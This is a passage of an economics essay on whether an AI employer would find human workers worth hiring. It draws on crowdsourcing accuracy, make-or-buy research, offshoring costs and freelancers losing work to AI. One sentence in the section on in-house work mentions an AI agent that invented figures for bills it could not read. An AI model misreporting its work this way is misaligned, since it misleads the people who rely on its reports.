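| 70% | 78% | 84% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |

One worker who is right 90 percent of the time is better than five who are each right 70 percent of the time, and costs less even at three times the wage. Going from one 70 percent worker to five costs four extra wages per question and prevents about 14 mistakes per hundred questions. The extra workers are worth hiring only if a mistake costs more than about 29 times the wage, or about $1.46 if each answer costs 5 cents.

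The buyer can save money by stopping as soon as three workers agree, which gives the same accuracy with an average of 3.9 answers instead of five. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) studied the same problem for people who buy labels to train software. They found that repeated labeling can, but does not always, improve quality, and that relabeling carefully chosen items is generally better than relabeling everything. Repetition also becomes more attractive when each item is expensive to obtain, because a wrong label then wastes the money spent on the item as well as the labeler's fee.

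Majority voting suits an AI employer because it replaces checking time with wages. If an hour of AI time is worth $9,000, ten seconds of checking costs $25. Hiring four more people to do the same task at $1 each costs $4, and a simple program can count the votes. But this works only when the answers are easy to compare, unlike building designs, and when the workers make different mistakes, since workers who share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

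### Paying a person and getting an AI

Workers also make the same mistakes if they all pass the question to the same language model. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33 to 46 percent of MTurk workers used one for a text-summarizing task. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). They checked whether participants copied the questions and pasted in answers from elsewhere, and asked them whether they had used AI. They flagged 83.7 percent of participants on MTurk but only 8 percent on Prolific, a site that caters to academic researchers. Each group had about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model.

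Suspected AI users gave more similar answers than the other participants. When asked whom they would invite to dinner, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, while only one of the other participants did. The suspected users also did worse on a simple comprehension question, which 67 percent of them passed, compared with 91 percent of the rest. Some of them may have been clicking at random on questions where they could not paste in an answer.

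Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 per survey on both Prolific and MTurk. If they flagged AI use correctly, each answer from a person without AI cost about $1.36 on Prolific and $7.67 on MTurk. They flagged no answers in a version of the Prolific survey that asked people not to use AI. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, but at least 27.5 percent of participants still seemed to use AI and 29.4 percent gave useless answers. This suggests that choosing reliable workers is cheaper than policing unreliable ones.

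Workers can use AI without cheating. Wang and colleagues let their freelancers use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the human workflows involved AI. People who used it for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster, while those who relied on it for the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they had to check and correct the output. But an AI employer has little reason to pay for an answer it could have generated itself. If the task required a person's opinion or a view independent of the employer's own, an AI-generated answer might be worthless.

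### How fallible people achieve very low failure rates

Aviation shows that people can be reliable enough to be useful even though they make mistakes. Pilots and mechanics make mistakes every day, but fewer than one airline flight in a million ends in a fatal accident. *Flight safety assessment based on an integrated human reliability quantification approach* estimates that human error causes more than 60 percent of flight accidents, directly or indirectly. That is a share of a very small number of accidents, and it has grown partly because mechanical failures have become rarer.

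Airlines pay a lot for this reliability. A large airliner has two pilots, who go through checklists together and check each other's actions. The checklists take only minutes, but the airline pays two skilled people for the whole flight. It also pays for their regular training and tests in simulators. In the United States, pilots generally need 1,500 flight hours before they can join an airline.

The costs are easier to measure in software. Panko cites a survey of 84 projects that spent 27 to 34 percent of their resources on testing, and a report that Microsoft's teams spent 40 to 60 percent of their working time on it. Testing that takes a third of the total adds 50 percent to the cost of the other work. Companies also have teams of three or more people read new code, which works best at about 100 lines an hour. At that rate, a team of four would spend four hours of labor on 100 lines containing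 perhaps three errors, and would typically find about two.

In clinical research, two people often enter the same data separately and a third settles any disagreements. Paulsen, Overgaard and Lauritsen (2012), in *Quality of Data Entry*, call this the gold standard, though a laborious one. Double entry had an error rate of 0.14 percent in the studies that Garza and colleagues pooled, about half the rate for single entry. At these rates, the second person types about 670 fields for each error that double entry prevents. Checks that take less work can sometimes do better. In *Double–blind control of the data manager*, a random check of 800 entries for age found one real mistake, while an electronic filter found 11 among 416.

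These methods raise the price of human work but need not take much of the employer's time. An airline pays a copilot to check the pilot, so its executives don't have to. An AI could likewise hire a crew whose members check one another, or a firm that has already trained such a crew. If the AI's own time were valuable enough, it could pay several people to do one person's job and still gain from the trade.

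## Do firms keep work in-house when it is hard to specify or measure?

An AI that wanted human work could hire a firm that trains and checks its own crew, or it could employ people and direct them itself. Economists have studied for decades how companies and governments make this choice, and they mostly find that employers contract out less of the work that is hard to specify or measure. This finding gives little support to the objection that people can be too much trouble to hire, because a company that drops a contractor usually gives the job to its own employees.

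### Why firms exist

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies exist if markets are so good at organizing work. Markets direct people through prices, but inside a company an employee moves to another division because a manager orders it, not because the pay is better (The Economist, *Coase's theory of the firm*, 2017). Coase's answer was that using a market is expensive. A restaurant that bought its cooking on the open market would have to find a cook, negotiate a price and agree on a contract for every dinner. Hiring a cook for the year and telling her each evening what to make is cheaper.

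A company stops growing when organizing one more task inside it costs as much as buying the result. A restaurant, for example, employs its cook but buys its electricity. In *Vertical Integration and Firm Boundaries*, a survey of the evidence, Lafontaine and Slade (2007) estimate that transactions inside US firms are worth about as much in total as those in markets.

Oliver Williamson, who turned Coase's idea into a testable theory, acknowledged in *The Logic of Economic Organization* (1988) that the idea began as a tautology. If a carmaker produces its own seats, anyone can say that buying them must have been more expensive, so the idea predicts nothing until someone says in advance which purchases will be expensive.

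Williamson's answer starts from investments that are worth much more with one partner than with any other. Suppose a supplier spends $1 million on a die that stamps doors for a single car model, and the die is worth $50,000 as scrap. Once the die is made, the carmaker can demand a lower price, because nobody else wants the doors. The supplier can also push for a higher price by threatening to stop deliveries the week before the launch. Contracts can't rule out all such threats because nobody can foresee every possibility, so real contracts are incomplete. Williamson called exploiting these gaps opportunism. He expected companies to bring such work in-house, especially when the work is complex or the future is uncertain.

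Little of this has to do with monitoring or verification, since the problem can arise even when the doors are perfect and both sides know it. The supplier has power because the carmaker cannot easily replace it, whereas the worry about human workers is that an AI could replace them too easily. A slow, unreliable supplier with ten rivals can't force worse terms on the carmaker. Evidence that companies avoid getting locked in to a supplier is therefore of little use in judging whether an AI would find it worthwhile to trade with people.

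### The cost of measuring

In *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets* (1982), Yoram Barzel started from the problem that buyers and sellers have to find out what they are trading. When shoppers pick through a crate of cherries that all sell at one price, each spends time looking for the best ones, but the searching doesn't produce any more cherries. In *Organizational Forms and Measurement Costs* (2005), Barzel argued that companies avoid some of this waste because employees gain little from manipulating the goods. A baker on a salary has little reason to hide yesterday's rolls under today's before sending them to the company's own shop. Conversely, in *Standards and the Form of Agreement* (2004), he predicted that clear standards would lead companies to make less and buy more, because both sides would know better what they had agreed to.

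Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz (1972) looked at teamwork, such as two movers carrying a piano, where nobody can say how much each person contributed. Suppose the movers split their earnings equally, and one of them could earn the pair another $40 with extra effort that he would want $30 for. The effort is worth making, but he would get only $20, so he doesn't make it. Alchian and Demsetz proposed having someone watch the team and keep whatever is left after paying the others, which gives that person a reason to watch carefully. On this account, monitoring is a large part of a company's purpose.

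It isn't obvious, though, whether an employer who has trouble monitoring should prefer employees or contractors, and Lafontaine and Slade found published claims for both. They reconciled the two by separating the measurement of results from the observation of behavior. In their model, a salesperson's pay depends partly on her sales and partly on what a manager sees of her effort. The best commission, as a share of the value of each sale, is

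c = 1/(1 + rS + S/B)

Here r is how much she dislikes risk, S is the variance that luck adds to her sales as a measure of effort, and B is the variance of the error in what the manager sees. If c is 1, she is an independent agent who keeps the full value of what she sells. If c is 0, she is an ordinary employee who earns a salary and no commission.

When r, S and B all equal 1, the best commission is a third. If sales become a worse guide to effort and S rises to 4, the best commission falls to a ninth, which favors using an employee. If the manager's view of effort becomes less accurate instead and B rises to 4, the best commission rises to four ninths, which favors paying an outside agent for results. Employers therefore have more reason to hire and supervise staff when results are hard to measure.

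### Salespeople, franchises and drug trials

Makers of electronic components can sell through their own staff or through independent representatives who work on commission. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein (1984) asked managers in this industry to respond to statements, including one that an individual salesperson's results are very hard to measure fairly. Lafontaine and Slade report that companies were significantly more likely to use their own staff where measurement was harder. Anderson's follow-up, *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee* (1985), covered 159 sales districts of 13 manufacturers. Its main finding was that the harder a salesperson's performance is to evaluate, the more likely the company is to employ its own sales force, replacing commission with surveillance. A third study found more in-house selling where sales take longer to complete, presumably because those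 sales are harder to connect with the work that produced them.

These companies had trouble verifying the work of people outside the firm, so they hired employees and monitored them more closely, even though monitoring takes up more of managers' time than paying a commission.

Restaurant and hotel chains tend to use outsiders where supervision is expensive. A chain can run an outlet itself or franchise it to an independent owner, who pays fees and keeps the remaining profit. Visiting a distant outlet to see whether the kitchen is clean is expensive. In the studies that Lafontaine and Slade collected, chains were more likely to franchise outlets that were far from headquarters or in rural areas. Every statistically significant result in those studies, which include two of trucking companies, fits the prediction that expensive supervision leads companies to use outsiders. This is encouraging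 for people who hope to work for an AI that has no time to watch them, but the chains needed a measure of results, in this case the outlet's takings, to use people they could not watch.

Drug companies divide their work similarly. Lafontaine and Slade describe a 2004 study by Pierre Azoulay, who found that they contract out clinical trials that mainly produce data and keep in-house those that also depend on producing knowledge. This fits the suggestion, made under Grace's post about ants, that an AI could treat people as a contract research organization. Such organizations get plenty of work, but their customers tend to keep in-house the work that is hardest to specify.

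### Which services do cities contract out?

The best figures on the size of the effect come from local government. *Contracting for Government Services* (Levin and Tadelis, 2007) combines surveys of 1,043 US cities, covering 41,227 cases of a city providing a particular service. Cities used only their own employees in 60 percent of these cases, used private contractors in 20 percent, and contracted with another public agency, such as the county, in 12 percent.

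In Levin and Tadelis's simple model, a city can pay an employee for time or a contractor for a result. Say a road repair takes an employee ten hours at an easy pace, and the city pays him $30 an hour, or $300. A contractor who gets a fixed sum for the finished repair has a reason to hurry. She does it in five hours and wants $40 an hour for the extra effort, so the job costs $200. But the city has to write down what counts as a finished repair and check that she has delivered it. It should use the contractor only if this costs less than the $100 it saves.

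In the model, it never makes sense to specify both the hours and the result. A contractor who has promised a smooth road will choose the cheapest way to produce one, so requiring her to spend ten hours on it as well can only raise the price.

Levin and Tadelis asked 23 city managers to rate 30 services on how hard it is to measure and monitor quality, how unpredictable the work is, and how hard it would be to replace the contractor. They combined the answers into a single score for how hard each service is to contract for. Police work was the hardest, while towing vehicles and reading utility meters were the easiest. Nearly 90 percent of cities that provided police services used their own employees. Private contractors did the towing in more than 80 percent of cities that provided it, and collected solid waste in more than 40 percent.

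Cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to use a private contractor for a service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for, a fall of about 40 percent from the average of 20 percent. They were also about a fifth less likely to use contractors for each standard deviation increase in how much residents cared about a service's quality.

Legal work is an exception. City managers rated it hard to contract for, yet cities often hire outside lawyers. Levin and Tadelis's explanation is that lawyers usually charge by the hour, so the city doesn't have to define a good result in advance. An employer can therefore use outsiders for work that is hard to specify if it is willing to pay for their time and trust them to use it well. Lawyers are probably easier to trust because they have licenses and reputations to lose.

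Practice seems to make contracting easier. For each additional service a city contracted out, it was 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to contract out any given other service. Levin and Tadelis tried to rule out the possibility that some cities simply like contractors by using differences in how easy each city's mix of services was to contract out. City managers also told them that writing and administering contracts is a skill. An AI that hired many people would get a lot of practice at it.

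### Car parts and ships

Some of the best-known studies concern lock-in more than measurement. Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, tested the theory on parts for General Motors and Ford. The companies were significantly more likely to make a part themselves if it took more engineering effort to design or was specific to one company. Monteverde and Teece, quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers* (2022), attributed this to what a supplier learns while helping to develop a part, which the carmaker cannot hand to another supplier like a book of blueprints.

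But engineering effort could also indicate complexity, and complex parts are harder to specify and inspect. Because the two explanations are hard to separate, Lafontaine and Slade list the result as evidence for both.

Monteverde and Teece noted that Japanese carmakers did less of the work in-house because their suppliers cooperated closely with them. Acquisition Talk, a blog on defense purchasing, adds that these carmakers still build things themselves, which makes it easier for them to judge what their suppliers are doing. It contrasts them with the US Defense Department, which has given up much of its own design and production. If this is right, an AI that can do a job itself has an advantage in supervising people who do it, because it can estimate how long the work should take and anticipate what can go wrong.

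Scott Masten, James Meehan and Edward Snyder (1991) studied naval shipbuilding and considered the cost of organizing work inside the company, which most of this research leaves out. A shipyard needs its parts in a certain order, so a late pump can delay all the work that depends on it. According to Lafontaine and Slade, the builder was significantly more likely to do work itself when on-time delivery mattered more, and when the work needed specialized skills and knowledge. Complexity had a U-shaped effect, with the yard most likely to keep the simplest and the most complex work. Its tendency to keep the simplest work is hard to explain if companies keep work because it is hard to specify. Perhaps some jobs are too small to be worth a contract.

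Lafontaine and Slade call the evidence for transaction-cost theory overwhelming, and found almost no significant results that contradicted it in research on whether manufacturers make their own inputs. Two meta-analyses, by Geyskens and colleagues (2006) and Crook and colleagues (2013), also found broad support for the theory's main predictions. But much of that support is about lock-in, so not all of it is evidence about monitoring and checking.

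### Weaknesses in the evidence

The most basic difficulty is that researchers cannot observe what the rejected option would have cost. They can see that cities keep policing in-house, for example, but they have to infer from the theory that contracting would have cost more. *Profit Centers Single Source Suppliers* (1991) makes the related criticism that earlier studies had not compared transaction costs inside the company with those outside it. In-house work might be common because contractors are hard to deal with or because employees are easy to deal with, and the two explanations lead to different conclusions about how burdensome it is to manage people.

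Comparing the costs of employers who chose differently doesn't solve this. Levin and Tadelis found that cities that contracted out 10 percent more of their services spent about 3 percent less per resident. Contractors might be cheaper, but cities with cheap contractors nearby might also use more of them, and frugal councils might both contract out more and spend less on everything else. Levin and Tadelis present the result as only suggestive, and they had no systematic data on service quality.

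It is also hard to tell which problem the cities were responding to. Of the 30 services, 23 scored either low on all three kinds of contracting difficulty or high on all three. Policing, for example, is hard to measure and unpredictable, and a city would struggle to find another police force at short notice. Levin and Tadelis concluded that they couldn't separate the effects of the three difficulties, so the 40 percent fall reflects all of them combined, and the part due to monitoring and verification alone could be much smaller.

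The ratings may be biased. Managers who have always seen city employees do the policing may find it hard to imagine a contract for it, in which case the usual practice would explain the rating, not the reverse. Most studies of companies also rely on interviews and questionnaires, because public data seldom show how specialized or complex a part is. Employers sometimes change the work and the worker at the same time. In Lafontaine and Slade's example, gasoline stations often switch from full service to self-service just as the oil company takes over from an independent dealer, so someone comparing the two kinds of station could easily mistake a cause for an effect.

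The theory about pay and risk has also clearly failed one test. It predicts that companies will run their riskiest outlets themselves, because a salaried manager doesn't have to bear the risk. Most studies found the opposite, and the few that supported the prediction had statistically insignificant results. This may be because local owners are better at responding to unpredictable customers. But economists proposed that explanation after seeing the results, which is a reason for some caution about the predictions that seem to have succeeded.

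### An AI can "make" without people

For AI, these weaknesses matter less than what the studies mean by "make". When a company makes something, it hires and supervises people. SpaceX, for example, cut its costs by building its own parts, and it employs thousands of people to do it. An AI could buy the same parts, hire people to make them, or make them using only machines. The studies consider only the first two options.

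Suppose dealing with people costs an employer the following invented amounts per job, including wages, errors and the employer's own time.

| | Easy to specify and check | Hard to specify and check |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | $55 | $90 |
| Employee | $70 | $75 |

A company would contract out the easy job and give the hard one to an employee. An AI might also be able to do either job without people. If that costs $80 per job, the AI should make the same choices as the company. At $65, it should still contract out the easy job but do the hard one itself. At $50, it should do both itself. The make-or-buy literature is about whether a contractor or an employee costs less for each kind of job. It doesn't cover the cost of doing the job without people, because the companies and cities studied mostly didn't have that option.

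The rise from $55 to $90 is the part that applies to AI. Any buyer, whether a city or an AI, has to say what it wants and find out whether it got it, which is harder for some jobs than for others. If an AI buys anything from people, it will probably start with work that has a clear test of success, such as towing a car or collecting data to a fixed protocol. Barzel's point about standards also applies, since anything that makes human work easier to measure should make it easier to sell.

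It is less certain how strongly an AI would respond to contracting difficulty. In cities with more than 50,000 residents, a service that was one standard deviation harder to contract for was 13.7 percentage points less likely to go to a private contractor. In the smallest cities, the difference was only 7.6 points. Levin and Tadelis suggest that small cities are less free to stop using contractors because they are often too small to run a service efficiently with their own staff, although large cities may also have more contractors to choose from. If large cities respond more strongly because they have a better alternative to contractors, an AI with a very good alternative might drop human contractors even more readily.

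The studies don't show that people stop doing work that is hard to specify or measure. Of the 13.7 points that private contractors lost in the largest cities, 8 went to the cities' own employees and 5.7 to other public agencies, so people still did the work. The studies could hardly have found otherwise, because they only examine who does work that somebody is already doing. Their data leave out jobs that nobody thought worth the trouble of handing to a person.

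One result comes closer to measuring work that employers gave up on. When a service was one standard deviation harder to contract for, about 6 percent fewer cities provided it at all. Some cities may have chosen to go without a service because it was hard to manage. But Levin and Tadelis say that the services a city is responsible for often depend on its history, and residents may get the same service from someone else. In Menlo Park, California, for instance, an independently elected commission runs the fire department.

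Cities employ police officers even though policing is the hardest service on the list to specify, which shows that people can be worth hiring even when their work is hard to check and nobody can write down exactly what they should do. This is some reason for optimism about human workers, but it may not apply when the employer is an AI. The cities were choosing between human police and no police, whereas an AI might be choosing between human workers and machines that do the same job.

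Employing people also solves the city's problem only because supervision is fairly cheap. In Levin and Tadelis's model, it costs almost nothing to specify an employee's hours and check that he works them. The model leaves out the manager who tells him which road to repair. That is reasonable for a city, but it omits the cost that matters most for an AI. If an AI's time is worth $9,000 an hour, two minutes spent giving directions during the ten-hour road repair would cost $300, as much as the employee's work. An AI that hired employees to avoid writing a specification could easily spend more time answering their questions than it saved. It could hire a human foreman to answer them, but it would still have to explain to the foreman what it wanted.

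An AI that keeps work in-house may also have to supervise it. If it hands the work to other AI systems, it has to check their results, because machines also turn in bad work that looks good, as the agent did when it invented figures for bills it couldn't read. Copies of the AI might share its aims, which would remove much of the opportunism that worried Williamson, but they could still make mistakes. If a report takes a minute to check whoever wrote it, the checking gives the AI no reason to prefer a machine. People are at a disadvantage only to the extent that their work needs more explaining or checking than a machine's, or costs more in wages and mistakes.

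## What do outsourcing and offshoring show about hidden costs?

A company that outsources work knows what the supplier will charge but often has little idea how much of its own staff's time the arrangement will take. In *The Hidden Costs of IT Outsourcing*, Barthélemy (2001) surveyed 50 outsourcing efforts and described four costs that companies tend to overlook: finding a supplier, moving the work over, managing the supplier, and switching to another supplier or taking the work back. These are transaction costs, and most are also handling costs of the kind an AI would face if it hired people. Buyer and supplier can communicate, and the supplier is often cheaper, so outsourcing should be worthwhile unless the handling costs outweigh the savings.

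### One software project, from search to rework

In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) followed six projects that a large German bank had sent to Indian firms. They conducted 27 interviews with people on both sides. In one project, the supplier had to rebuild the software behind the bank's current accounts, merging two old systems into one for a fixed price.

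Dibbern and colleagues looked only at costs that arose after the bank signed its contracts, which excludes the cost of finding a supplier. According to destinationCRM's *Companies Need a Better Grasp of Outsourcing Costs*, outside advisers typically charge 1 to 2.5 percent of a deal's annual cost to help a company choose a supplier and negotiate. Barthélemy found that companies often try to spend as little as possible at this stage, which raises their costs later.

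The next job was to specify the new software. The bank expected the Indian programmers to work out what the old system did with their own analysis tools, but they couldn't. The system was more than 25 years old and followed some business rules that the bank's business staff no longer knew. The documentation was enormous but still had gaps. The bank's employees ended up doing much more of the specification and design than they had planned.

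The bank also had to teach the programmers how it worked. It brought in two German consultants who had worked for it before, and they helped a good deal. The programmers rarely admitted that they hadn't understood something, so the bank's staff started asking them to explain things back.

The cost of supervision is easier to find. Leslie Willcocks of the London School of Economics told Tech Monitor that companies spend about 4 to 8 percent of the contract on the in-house staff they need to manage a supplier. An older survey by people3, a Gartner company, found that managing a contract cost 4.5 percent on average, and Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports that it can reach 15 percent.

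Costs of this size don't usually cancel out a deal's savings. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on in-house work that a supplier would do for $8 million. Managing the supplier at the top rate of 15 percent costs $1.2 million, and advice on choosing one costs up to $200,000. The company still saves at least $600,000 in the first year.

The bank suffered because its employees did so much of the supplier's work. They sometimes built their own version of a piece of software to check whether the supplier's was right, and they flew to India to help with the testing. Hiring someone frees no time when checking their work means doing it again, and paying them a lower wage doesn't solve that problem.

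One of the bank's managers said that the supplier was supposed to do 60 percent of the work but did only 30 percent, leaving the bank to do 70. Suppose the whole job would have cost 100 in-house and the supplier charged half the bank's own cost for its share. The bank would have expected to pay the supplier 30 and spend 40 in-house, for a total of 70. If the price was fixed, the bank still paid the supplier 30 but spent 70 in-house, so the total was 100 and it saved nothing.

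That price is invented, because the bank didn't keep the records needed for a real calculation. Nobody counted the hours employees spent helping the supplier, even though one manager on another project described working days of 14 to 16 hours. The manager of a third project, a billing system, guessed that the three extra people he needed to coordinate the supplier's staff easily added €600,000. Dibbern and colleagues therefore rated each project's extra costs as high, medium or low instead of measuring them.

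### Why some projects took more managing

The six projects differed mainly in how much a programmer had to know about this particular bank.

| Project | Knowledge of the bank needed | Extra costs for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the current-account system | High | High |
| Building a billing system for corporate customers | High | High |
| Maintaining a payment platform | Medium to high | Medium to high |
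| Maintaining a subsidiary's payment software | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Maintaining systems for customer access | Medium | Low |
| Building a web portal with market information | Low to medium | Low to medium |

The web portal was mostly a technical job. The programmers had to display information such as exchange rates, but they didn't need to understand the calculations behind it. For the payment platform, by contrast, the project manager estimated that only 60 percent of the necessary knowledge was written down and the rest was in people's heads.

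Dibbern and colleagues expected some of the extra cost to come from guarding against suppliers who cut corners, as transaction-cost theory predicts, but they found little sign of this. The bank's staff described the programmers as motivated and hard-working, but the software often fell short because the programmers had misunderstood what it was for. Missing context therefore explains more of the cost than moral hazard does. This makes the objection to hiring humans harder to answer, because even honest and diligent people can need a lot of managing.

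Staff turnover added to the extra costs, since each newcomer needed the same explanations again. The bank's extra costs on the current-account project were high even though the supplier lost only 7 to 8 percent of its staff a year, compared with an Indian average that its manager put at about 30 percent.

A supplier's experience with the bank helped when it was relevant to the new project. The customer-access project cost the bank little extra, partly because the supplier's project leader had already worked on another of the bank's projects and knew how its systems fitted together. The supplier on the current-account project had also worked for the bank, but on very different software.

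Language caused few problems, because almost everyone involved spoke English. Distance mattered more, since people could settle in a short meeting what otherwise took several rounds of calls and emails.

All of this comes from one bank, and Dibbern and colleagues deliberately chose some projects that had gone well and some that had gone badly. The study is good evidence of how handling costs arise, but it can't show how often they wipe out the savings.

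### How often do buyers get it wrong?

Estimates of how often outsourcing and offshoring fail vary widely. Barthélemy reports that about 14 percent of outsourcing operations counted as failures. Out-Law reports that in the people3 survey, 18.4 percent of companies saved nothing by outsourcing their IT, and 21.1 percent saved more than 20 percent. Dibbern and colleagues cite earlier research which found that offshoring could save 20 to 50 percent, but that about half of offshore projects saved nothing or raised costs.

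The most careful figures come from Larsen, Manning and Pedersen (2013), in *Uncovering the Hidden Costs of Offshoring*. They used survey data on 531 projects in which 183 American and European companies moved work such as IT, call centers and engineering abroad. In 48 percent of the projects the company used its own foreign office, and in the rest it hired an outside supplier. For each project, Larsen and colleagues subtracted the savings achieved from the savings expected, both as a percentage of total costs. A company that expected to save 30 percent and saved 20 had a shortfall of 10 points.

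The average shortfall was 6.7 points. Of the projects, 52 percent had no shortfall, 27 percent had one of 10 points or less, and about 21 percent had a larger one. Larsen and colleagues excluded the few projects that saved more than expected, so the true average shortfall was somewhat smaller.

Companies saved about the same amount on projects with outside suppliers as on projects in their own foreign offices. The average shortfall was larger with outside suppliers, at 7.9 points compared with 5.3, because companies had expected more from them. The difference therefore doesn't show that outsiders are more trouble than employees.

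Shortfalls in the outsourced projects were larger for complex tasks and smaller for standardized ones. In companies' own foreign offices, task complexity made no significant difference. This fits the finding that employers prefer their own staff for work that is hard to specify.

When the two countries had different languages, the shortfall was about 3 points larger. That is a modest cost for a company that hopes to save 20 or 30 percent.

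More years of offshoring experience did not significantly reduce the shortfall in general. Experience did reduce it for companies whose own foreign offices were spread over many countries and services. The effect was similar but statistically weak for complex work done by outside suppliers.

A shortfall also counts only the handling costs that a company didn't expect. A company that expects to spend a fifth of its budget on supervision, and does, has no shortfall, while one that expects to spend nothing and spends a twentieth has a shortfall of 5 points. Experience might therefore have improved companies' forecasts without making their suppliers easier to manage.

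### The Boeing 787

Boeing's 787 program is a well-known case of a company underestimating how much coordination outsourcing would take. Boeing asked its suppliers to design and build large sections of the plane, which its own workers would then join together in a few days. The first sections arrived unfinished, with parts missing, and Boeing's workers had to do unplanned work to complete them. Boeing had promised the first delivery for May 2008 but made it in September 2011. In 2009 it bought one supplier's South Carolina factory for $580 million to run the work itself. The Seattle Times estimated in 2011 that the program had cost more than $32 billion.

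Outsourcing caused only part of the delay. The 787 was the first large airliner with a mostly composite body, and Boeing's machinists went on strike for eight weeks in 2008. Boeing took some work back but kept using suppliers, and Mitsubishi still builds the wings in Japan.

Other buyers reacted similarly. Nasscom, the trade association for India's technology industry, estimates that the industry exported about $224 billion of software and services in the 2025 fiscal year. Buyers have had decades to learn how hard it is to explain an old computer system to someone on another continent, and many still find offshoring worthwhile.

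### How unknown workers get hired

Jobs on freelance websites are much smaller, so a buyer can't spend long on any one worker. *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms* (Stanton and Thomas, 2025) cites an estimate that 160 million people are registered on such sites, many more than there are jobs. Most applicants are strangers to the buyer, and many have never had a job on the site.

For *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais posted ten-hour data-entry jobs on oDesk, which later became part of Upwork, and hired 952 applicants at random. She then rated their work publicly, in more detail for some than for others. Over the next two months, the inexperienced workers she had hired earned nearly three times as much as similar applicants she had turned down.

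Ten hours of typing can't have made the workers much more productive, so they probably benefited mainly from the rating. The first employer pays to find out whether a worker is any good, and later employers learn this for free. Each employer therefore has too little reason to try a newcomer, even when the market as a whole would benefit. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, her experiment was worth more than it cost.

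Agencies can provide a similar guarantee. In *Landing the First Job* (2016), Christopher Stanton and Catherine Thomas studied small outsourcing agencies on the same site. Inexperienced workers who belonged to an agency were more likely to find jobs, and earned higher wages, than similar independent workers. The advantage shrank once good independent workers had collected good reviews. Buyers apparently treated membership as a sign of quality and relied on it less when they had better information.

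Even help with the search for candidates can increase hiring. Horton (2012), in *Computer-Mediated Matchmaking*, had software recommend candidates to randomly chosen employers on an online job site. In one group of employers, this raised the share of vacancies filled by nearly 17 percent. Some of those employers must otherwise have given up on hiring anyone, at least on that site.

These results weaken the reliability objection. An employer testing each worker on its own might need to check hundreds of jobs before it could stop. A public rating spreads that expense over many employers, and an AI could use the same ratings. But a worker can't learn from a rating what a particular buyer wants, and missing context caused the German bank's high costs.

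### When buyers replace freelancers with AI

None of these buyers had a machine that could do the work instead, but buyers on freelance sites now often have one. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied payments that US companies made through Ramp, the expense-management firm where he works. Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* summarizes the results. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of the companies' spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 percent to 0.14 percent, while the share that went to AI developers rose from zero to nearly 3 percent. More than half of the companies that had used freelancers in 2022 had stopped entirely.

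To separate the effect of AI from other trends, Stevens compared companies that had relied on freelancers to different degrees, before and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The companies that had relied on freelancers most moved to AI fastest. Among the most exposed companies, each dollar less spent on freelancers came with only about 3 cents more spent on AI.

There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. A company that spent heavily on freelancers before ChatGPT may have been working on an unusual project and would have cut back anyway. Some companies may have started paying the same freelancers directly. Most of the new spending on AI can't have replaced spending on freelancers from these sites, because AI spending rose by more than five times as much as freelancer spending fell.

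### Did the most troublesome work go first?

Ramp's economists think freelancers lost work early because their jobs are well-defined tasks, such as designing a logo or writing a blog post, that need little knowledge of the company. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if buyers left freelancers because people are hard to instruct and check. In that case, the work that needed the most instruction and checking should have gone first. The economists add that a freelancer is easy to drop, since the company owes no severance and can just stop posting jobs.

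This is only moderate evidence against handling costs as the main cause. Companies seldom post hard-to-specify work on freelance sites, so there was little of it there to lose. The payment data also end in September 2025 and don't cover newer AI agents that can take on longer projects.

Price is a simpler explanation. If the 3 cents on the dollar reflects the price of the same work from AI, a job that cost $100 from a freelancer costs $3 from an AI. The buyer should stay with the freelancer only if explaining, checking and correcting the AI's version takes at least $97 more of the buyer's time than the freelancer's version would. That is very unlikely for a blog post. Buyers would choose AI for most such jobs even if freelancers needed no supervision.

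The kinds of worker affected also suggest that unreliability was not the main reason freelancers lost work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that demand fell most for freelance work that depends on language, while demand for some technical work rose. Highly rated freelancers lost work too, although the effect was not always statistically significant. If buyers had mainly wanted to avoid unreliable workers, good ratings should have protected freelancers more.

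Buyers still hire people for jobs that look fairly hard to specify. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, found no simple pattern of tasks common on ChatGPT disappearing from Upwork. Job postings related to AI combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before, and their fixed-price budgets were about 52 percent higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. Some of these clients may be paying a freelancer to instruct an AI and check its output, a service that an AI client would have less use for.

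AI can also lower freelancers' prices, whether or not they want it to. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, most of whom used AI and expected it to shrink their market. When clients know how fast the tools are, they start to base the price on the shorter time. This makes freelancers cheaper to hire but doesn't reduce the time a buyer spends choosing and briefing them.

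For small jobs, the time a buyer spends hiring someone may matter as much as the price. If a buyer whose time is worth $60 an hour spends 20 minutes reading applications for a $20 job, the reading costs as much as the job. A buyer who uses a chatbot has no applications to read. Stevens's payment records don't include the buyer's time, so they can't be used to separate the effect of this saving from the effect of the lower price. A better test would compare jobs that AI does equally cheaply but that differ in how long it takes to find and brief a person.

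The buyers in all these studies were also people. A manager who replaces a freelancer with an AI still has to tell the AI what to write and read the result, so much of the handling cost remains. An AI that does a job itself doesn't have to explain it to anyone. The freelance data may therefore understate how much handling costs would matter to an AI employer, especially one whose time is worth far more than a human manager's.

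## What happens to hiring when monitoring becomes cheaper?

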